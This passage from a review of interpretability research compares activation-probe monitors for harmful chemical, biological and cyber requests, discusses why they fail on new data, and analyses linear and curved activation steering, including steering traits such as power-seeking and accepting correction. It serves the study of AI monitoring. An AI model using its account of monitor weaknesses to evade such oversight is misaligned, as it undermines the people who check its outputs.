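*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's defences, reports that a linear probe on the activations of all layers was about as robust as separately fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both refused 0.1% of ordinary requests. The probe was less accurate when it used fewer layers. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 dimensions, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, which is negligible next to the computation needed to run the model.

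The newest comparison, by Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, covers long sessions in which a model uses software tools. They divided 6,282 test sessions into passages and measured how well monitors detected harmful passages. Their design, the Iris Cyber Probe, is a recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters that updates a memory at each token. They set every monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data. The ranking score in the table measures how well a monitor separates harmful from harmless passages when the false alarm rate is below 10%. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

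| Monitor | Harmful passages found | Harmless passages flagged | Ranking score | Harmful sessions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 0.884 | 94.1% |
| Neural network on each token | 83.3% | 8.7% | 0.835 | 92.7% |
| Attention with fixed weights rule | 88.4% | 16.7% | 0.786 | 93.0% |
| Attention that compares tokens | 95.5% | 16.0% | 0.871 | 94.8% |
| Kimi K3, prompted as a classifier | 72.7% | 7.2% | 0.781 | 92.6% |

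Memory helps monitors locate harmful passages, but all the monitors are about equally good at detecting that a session contains one. On isolated requests, with little earlier text to use, the recurrent probe and the per-token neural network had almost identical ranking scores (0.867 and 0.866), and the language model classifiers did slightly better. The comparison does not include a plain linear probe, so it shows the value of memory but not of nonlinearity in general.

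The monitor runs fast enough for a deployed system. With 64 simultaneous users, it reduced the model's output in tokens per second by 0.6% when the monitor had its own GPU and by 4.8% when the two shared one.

A good detector may still add little to a model's existing safeguards. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* studied 15 models and found that these monitors did no better than the models' own behaviour when both had the same false-alarm rate.

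### Training data or geometry?

The evidence so far suggests that monitors of harmful requests fail mainly because of their training data rather than geometry. Oldfield and colleagues found that more complex probes closed little of the gap between validation and test data, while Kramár and colleagues fixed the attention probe by training it on long examples. Labels also mattered. When Alfano and colleagues trained the same recurrent design with one label per session instead of one per passage, its ranking score for harmful requests fell from 0.900 to 0.641, a much larger difference than any between the designs in their main comparison. With the same thresholds, the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic sessions but 6.9% of harmless sessions from real use, although its training data included both kinds.

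But a failure on new data can also have a geometric cause. In the example with five features in a plane, a probe trained on texts with one feature each classifies such texts perfectly but makes errors on texts with two. No amount of training on pairs would produce a linear probe that works, even though the failure looks like a problem with the training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a boundary that is linear in the concepts may not be linear in the activations, so linear methods can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In the paper's experiments, sparse autoencoders also failed on new combinations, mainly because they had learned the wrong vectors for the concepts, which better training could in principle correct.

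The most direct way to separate the explanations is to train a linear probe on examples from the new distribution and test it on other examples from that distribution. If the probe succeeds, a suitable direction exists and the training data caused the original failure. If it fails but a nonlinear probe trained on the same examples succeeds, the linear readout is the obstacle, at least for that choice of labels. If both fail, the model may not represent the concept at that layer, or there may be too few examples. Kramár and colleagues ran this test for long prompts with an attention probe. The same test with a linear probe would show whether the linear readout is ever the problem on long prompts.

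Researchers could also distinguish interference from a shortage of training data by keeping the amount of data fixed. If interference causes the errors, they should increase with the number of features present in a text (k) and decrease with the width of the model (d), roughly as √(k/d). For relations, researchers could use pairs of texts that contain the same people and topics but swap who misleads whom. If a probe that adds up scores for single activations stays at chance on these pairs, while a dot-product readout trained on the same examples succeeds, the first probe fails because of its form.

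## What do the limits mean for steering along a straight line?

To steer a model, we add a fixed vector s, usually multiplied by a strength α, to its activation x. As α grows, x + αs moves along a straight line. The method assumes that one vector suits every starting point and that adding half of it makes half of the change. Both assumptions can fail when concepts form a hierarchy or lie on a curve.

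### One vector, many starting points

In the exact squared embedding of the five-node taxonomy, where every edge has its own perpendicular direction, bird is at (1, 0, 1, 0) and fish is at (1, 0, 0, 1). The coordinates stand for animal, plant, bird and fish. The vector that turns bird into fish is therefore

(1, 0, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 0, −1, 1),

which removes the bird component and adds the fish component. Adding it to plant, at (0, 1, 0, 0), gives (0, 1, −1, 1). Probes with a threshold of ½ would read this point as a plant and a fish but not an animal, and its bird score of −1 belongs to no node.

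The vector does work for any node below bird. A robin has bird's coordinates plus one of its own, so adding the vector moves it to where it would be if robins were a kind of fish. For every other node, the vector subtracts a component the node doesn't have. Independent yes-or-no attributes are much easier to steer. If each attribute has its own coordinate, adding 1 to that coordinate is correct for every item that lacks the attribute, which is half of all possible combinations.

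Researchers often compute a steering vector as a difference between averages. The average of the four nodes other than fish is (½, ¼, ¼, 0), so the steering vector towards fish is (½, −¼, −¼, 1). Adding it to bird gives (1½, −¼, ¾, 1), which counts as both a bird and a fish. Sakata and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the vector for each item's own parent, but their steering still often failed.

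A vector can also fail to carry over between domains that vary in the same way. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, compared words for states of water, such as "ice", "cold water" and "steam", with temperatures in Celsius. They computed a steering vector for each of 18 water words and 131 temperatures in the small model Gemma 2 2B. They then paired colder water words with warmer ones, took the difference between the two vectors in each of 49 pairs, and did the same for the matching temperatures.

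The two domains have similar arrangements. When two of these differences are similar for water, the matching differences for temperature tend to be similar too, with a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the pairing of words with temperatures is shuffled. But a water difference and its temperature counterpart point in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07. Even within one domain there is no single "warmer" direction, since the average cosine between differences is 0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius.

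Cowley and colleagues found the same pattern for the metaphors of argument as war, ideas as food and importance as size. For example, "attack" and "defend" are arranged among war words much as "criticise" and "justify" are among words for argument. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the results for temperature, argument as war and importance as size held at every layer they tested. The result for ideas as food held at only some layers. Only two of ten pairs of professions, such as medicine and law, showed a clear match.

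If these vectors control the model's behaviour, a vector that makes water hotter should barely change a thermometer reading. Cowley and colleagues did not test this, and many of the temperature vectors steered the model poorly even towards their own temperatures.

### Halfway between two concepts

Suppose that we have the correct vector for a particular pair of nodes, u and v, which are m edges apart. In the exact squared embedding, the path from u to v consists of m perpendicular steps of length 1. The node k edges along the path has taken the first k steps in full and none of the others. A point that is a fraction t of the way along the straight line has instead taken a fraction t of every step. The two differ by 1 − t in k coordinates and by t in the other m − k, so their squared distance is

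k(1 − t)² + (m − k)t² = mt² + k(1 − 2t).

Halfway along the line, t is ½ and the second term vanishes. The point is then at squared distance m/4 from every node on the path, including both ends. (The nodes of the path are corners of an m-dimensional cube, and the midpoint is its centre.)

The distance increases with k before the midpoint and decreases with k after it, so the nearest node is u in the first half and v in the second. An intermediate node is never nearer than both ends. For bird and plant, with animal and organism between them, the squared distances change as follows.

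| Share of the way from bird to plant | Bird | Animal | Organism | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Nodes off the path are even farther from the midpoint, because each edge between them and the path adds 1 to the squared distance. The midpoint is equally far from every node on the path whether or not the edges have equal lengths, as long as they are perpendicular.

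Partial steering from bird to plant does not produce a more general concept along the way, such as "some animal", because all the features that differ between the two ends reach the threshold of ½ at the same point. To pass through the intermediate nodes, we would have to add the steps one at a time, following a path with a right-angled turn at every node.

### Concepts on curves

A network could represent concepts with a range of values, such as colours, dates and ages, along a curve or surface. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, call this a representation manifold. In their theory, each value of a concept has its own direction in activation space, and nearby values have nearby directions. A timeline is then a curve with two ends, and a yearly cycle is a loop.

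In a text embedding model from OpenAI, colours and dates each form a loop, with the colours in the order of the colour wheel. In GPT-2 small, the years from 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in almost perfect order. The circles of days and months in Mistral 7B weave up and down through a third dimension, though they look flat from above.

Modell and colleagues suggest that a model uses more dimensions than a loop needs because the extra bends let later layers read more functions of the concept linearly. Suppose a value z runs from 0 to 1. If the model stores only z, a threshold can separate low values from high ones but cannot pick out the middle. If it stores the point (z, z²), a threshold on the linear score z − z² can pick out the middle, because the score is 0 at both ends and ¼ at z = ½.

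The curvature that provides this benefit also makes straight-line steering less accurate. The midpoint between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (½, ½), but the value ½ is stored at (½, ¼). The score that picks out middle values is 0 everywhere on the straight line. More generally, a direction readout changes at a constant rate along a line, so a probe whose output is below its threshold at both ends stays below it everywhere between them.

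A model may represent a concept along a curve in its activations without using that curve to compute. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) gives evidence that models use their circles of days and months to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" It also notes that GPT-2 has these circles but almost always fails such questions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle, yet works out "six months after August" by ordinary base-10 addition, with the same neurons it uses to add numbers.

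### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?". At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities to describe how its answers normally vary.

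They then moved the activation from one answer's average to another's, either in a straight line or along the curve. The last two columns of the table give how far the model's outputs differed from the normal ones during each move.

| Task | Correlation with distance between outputs, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, along the curve | Deviation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
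| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the deviation was 2.8 times smaller along the curved path than along the straight one. On the curved path, the most likely answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it jumped between answers that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". This jumping resembles the jump at the midpoint in a tree. It would be surprising if the days lay on a flat circle, because a straight line from Monday to Thursday would then pass nearest to Tuesday and then Wednesday.

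The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Both curves pass through the answers in their known order, so distance along either curve is roughly proportional to the number of steps between two answers. Seven perpendicular vectors with no circular arrangement would also give a near-perfect correlation if the outputs for neighbouring days were about equally far apart. The steering results are more informative, but a path through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday should produce those answers along the way. Both paths also end at the same activation, so the curve has an advantage only for partial steering.

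The researchers also ran a test in the opposite direction, and its result is harder to dismiss. They searched for activations that would make the model's outputs follow their normal curve. In the days task, the path they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The curve was also the better match in the other three tasks.

The largest contrast comes from a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Distances along the curve correlated with behaviour at r = 0.99 and straight-line distances at only 0.06, partly because the two ends of the track have neighbouring activations. However, the researchers calculated "behaviour" as a set of probabilities from the activation's distance to the average for each position, so the correlations compare two descriptions of the same activations. The decoded images are better evidence.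 They showed the car moving smoothly up the hill when the activations followed the curve, but blurred or ambiguously placed halfway along the straight line.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A fitted curve also passes through points where the model's activations may never fall. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether these points are meaningful for the days of the week. When they moved an activation around the circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the outputs barely changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. At layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues steered, the change was smoother. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smoother change to activations near the output determining the model's answer more directly.

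They also looked for something that the gaps could represent:

- Time of day does not fill them. Moving halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.
- Uncertainty does not fill them either. When a prompt was undecided between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days.
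- In almost 33,000 excerpts of web text, the surrounding words shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

The days therefore behave more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous ring, and a curved path between neighbours may be no more meaningful than a straight one. But days take only seven values, so concepts with more values, such as colours or ages, could behave differently.

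If context shifts the representations of all seven days together, the difference between Monday and Tuesday is about the same in every sentence, so ordinary steering can use one fixed vector to turn Monday into Tuesday.

### Curved steering of behaviour

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses curved paths to steer traits such as power-seeking and humour. The method extends each activation with products of its coordinates, finds the 20 directions in which the extended data vary most, and moves in a straight line within the space those directions span. This line corresponds to a curved path in the original activation space, and the path's direction and length depend on the starting point.

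The baseline was the difference between the average activations with and without the trait. For the four behaviours in the table, the figures are the percentage points that steering added to the probability of the matching answer to a two-option question. For the four styles, they are the increase in a score out of 100 given by a language model judge.

| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
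|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The curved method did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons and the straight method in 5. The curved method's advantage was clearest for behaviours, but in Llama the straight method did better for three of the four styles.

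Whether curvature explains these gains is uncertain. Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress each activation into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They divided the length of the shortest curved path between two activations by their straight-line distance, and took ratios above 1 as evidence of curvature. But they measured the path in the units of activation space and the straight line in the units of the compressed space. If reconstruction doubled every length, the ratio would be 2 even for a flat surface.

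The gains could also come from adapting the vector to each starting point, which a taxonomy requires too. Raval and colleagues clustered Llama's activations for accepting correction and found that the best vector for each cluster differed substantially from the overall one. But accepting correction was the only behaviour for which the straight line did better than the curved method in Llama, so the curved method does not always do better when the best direction varies.

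A straight path may also fail because its activations are too short. Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation, and the midpoint between two vectors of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart has a length of ½. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports, from tests on seven models, that direction carries most of the information about a concept, but that length affects how stable steering is. Correcting the length of activations on a straight path could therefore remove some of the advantage of a curved path.

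### When a straight line is good enough

Many of the concepts that people want to steer are one-place concepts with no intermediate values. Lee and colleagues list studies that found linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, political perspective and other concepts. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested curved steering on abstract concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, and note that the geometry of these concepts may be harder to infer from a model's outputs.

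Short steps along a smooth curve are also nearly straight. On a circle of radius 1, the straight line between two points an angle θ apart misses the circle by at most 1 − cos(θ/2), or about θ²/8 for small angles in radians. Halving a small step reduces this error to about a quarter. For seven evenly spaced days, the error is 0.10 between neighbours but 0.78 between days three apart. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers between personas along a curve, notes that the straight and curved methods are equivalent where the surface is locally flat. In a tree, by contrast, even a two-edge path is far from straight.

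How distorted a curve appears depends on the distance we compare it with. Modell and colleagues found that distances along GPT-2's curve of years do not match the number of years between them, because recent years are more spread out. They then kept the same activations but replaced each year with the logarithm of how long it came before 2019, when GPT-2 was released. The correlation between distances along the curve and differences in these logarithms was 0.99.

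The choice of distance in activation space also affects which concept is nearest to a steered activation. But a linear change of coordinates keeps straight lines straight and preserves their midpoints. If the probe score for an intermediate concept is below its threshold at both ends of a line, steering along that line cannot raise the score above the threshold, whichever distance we use.
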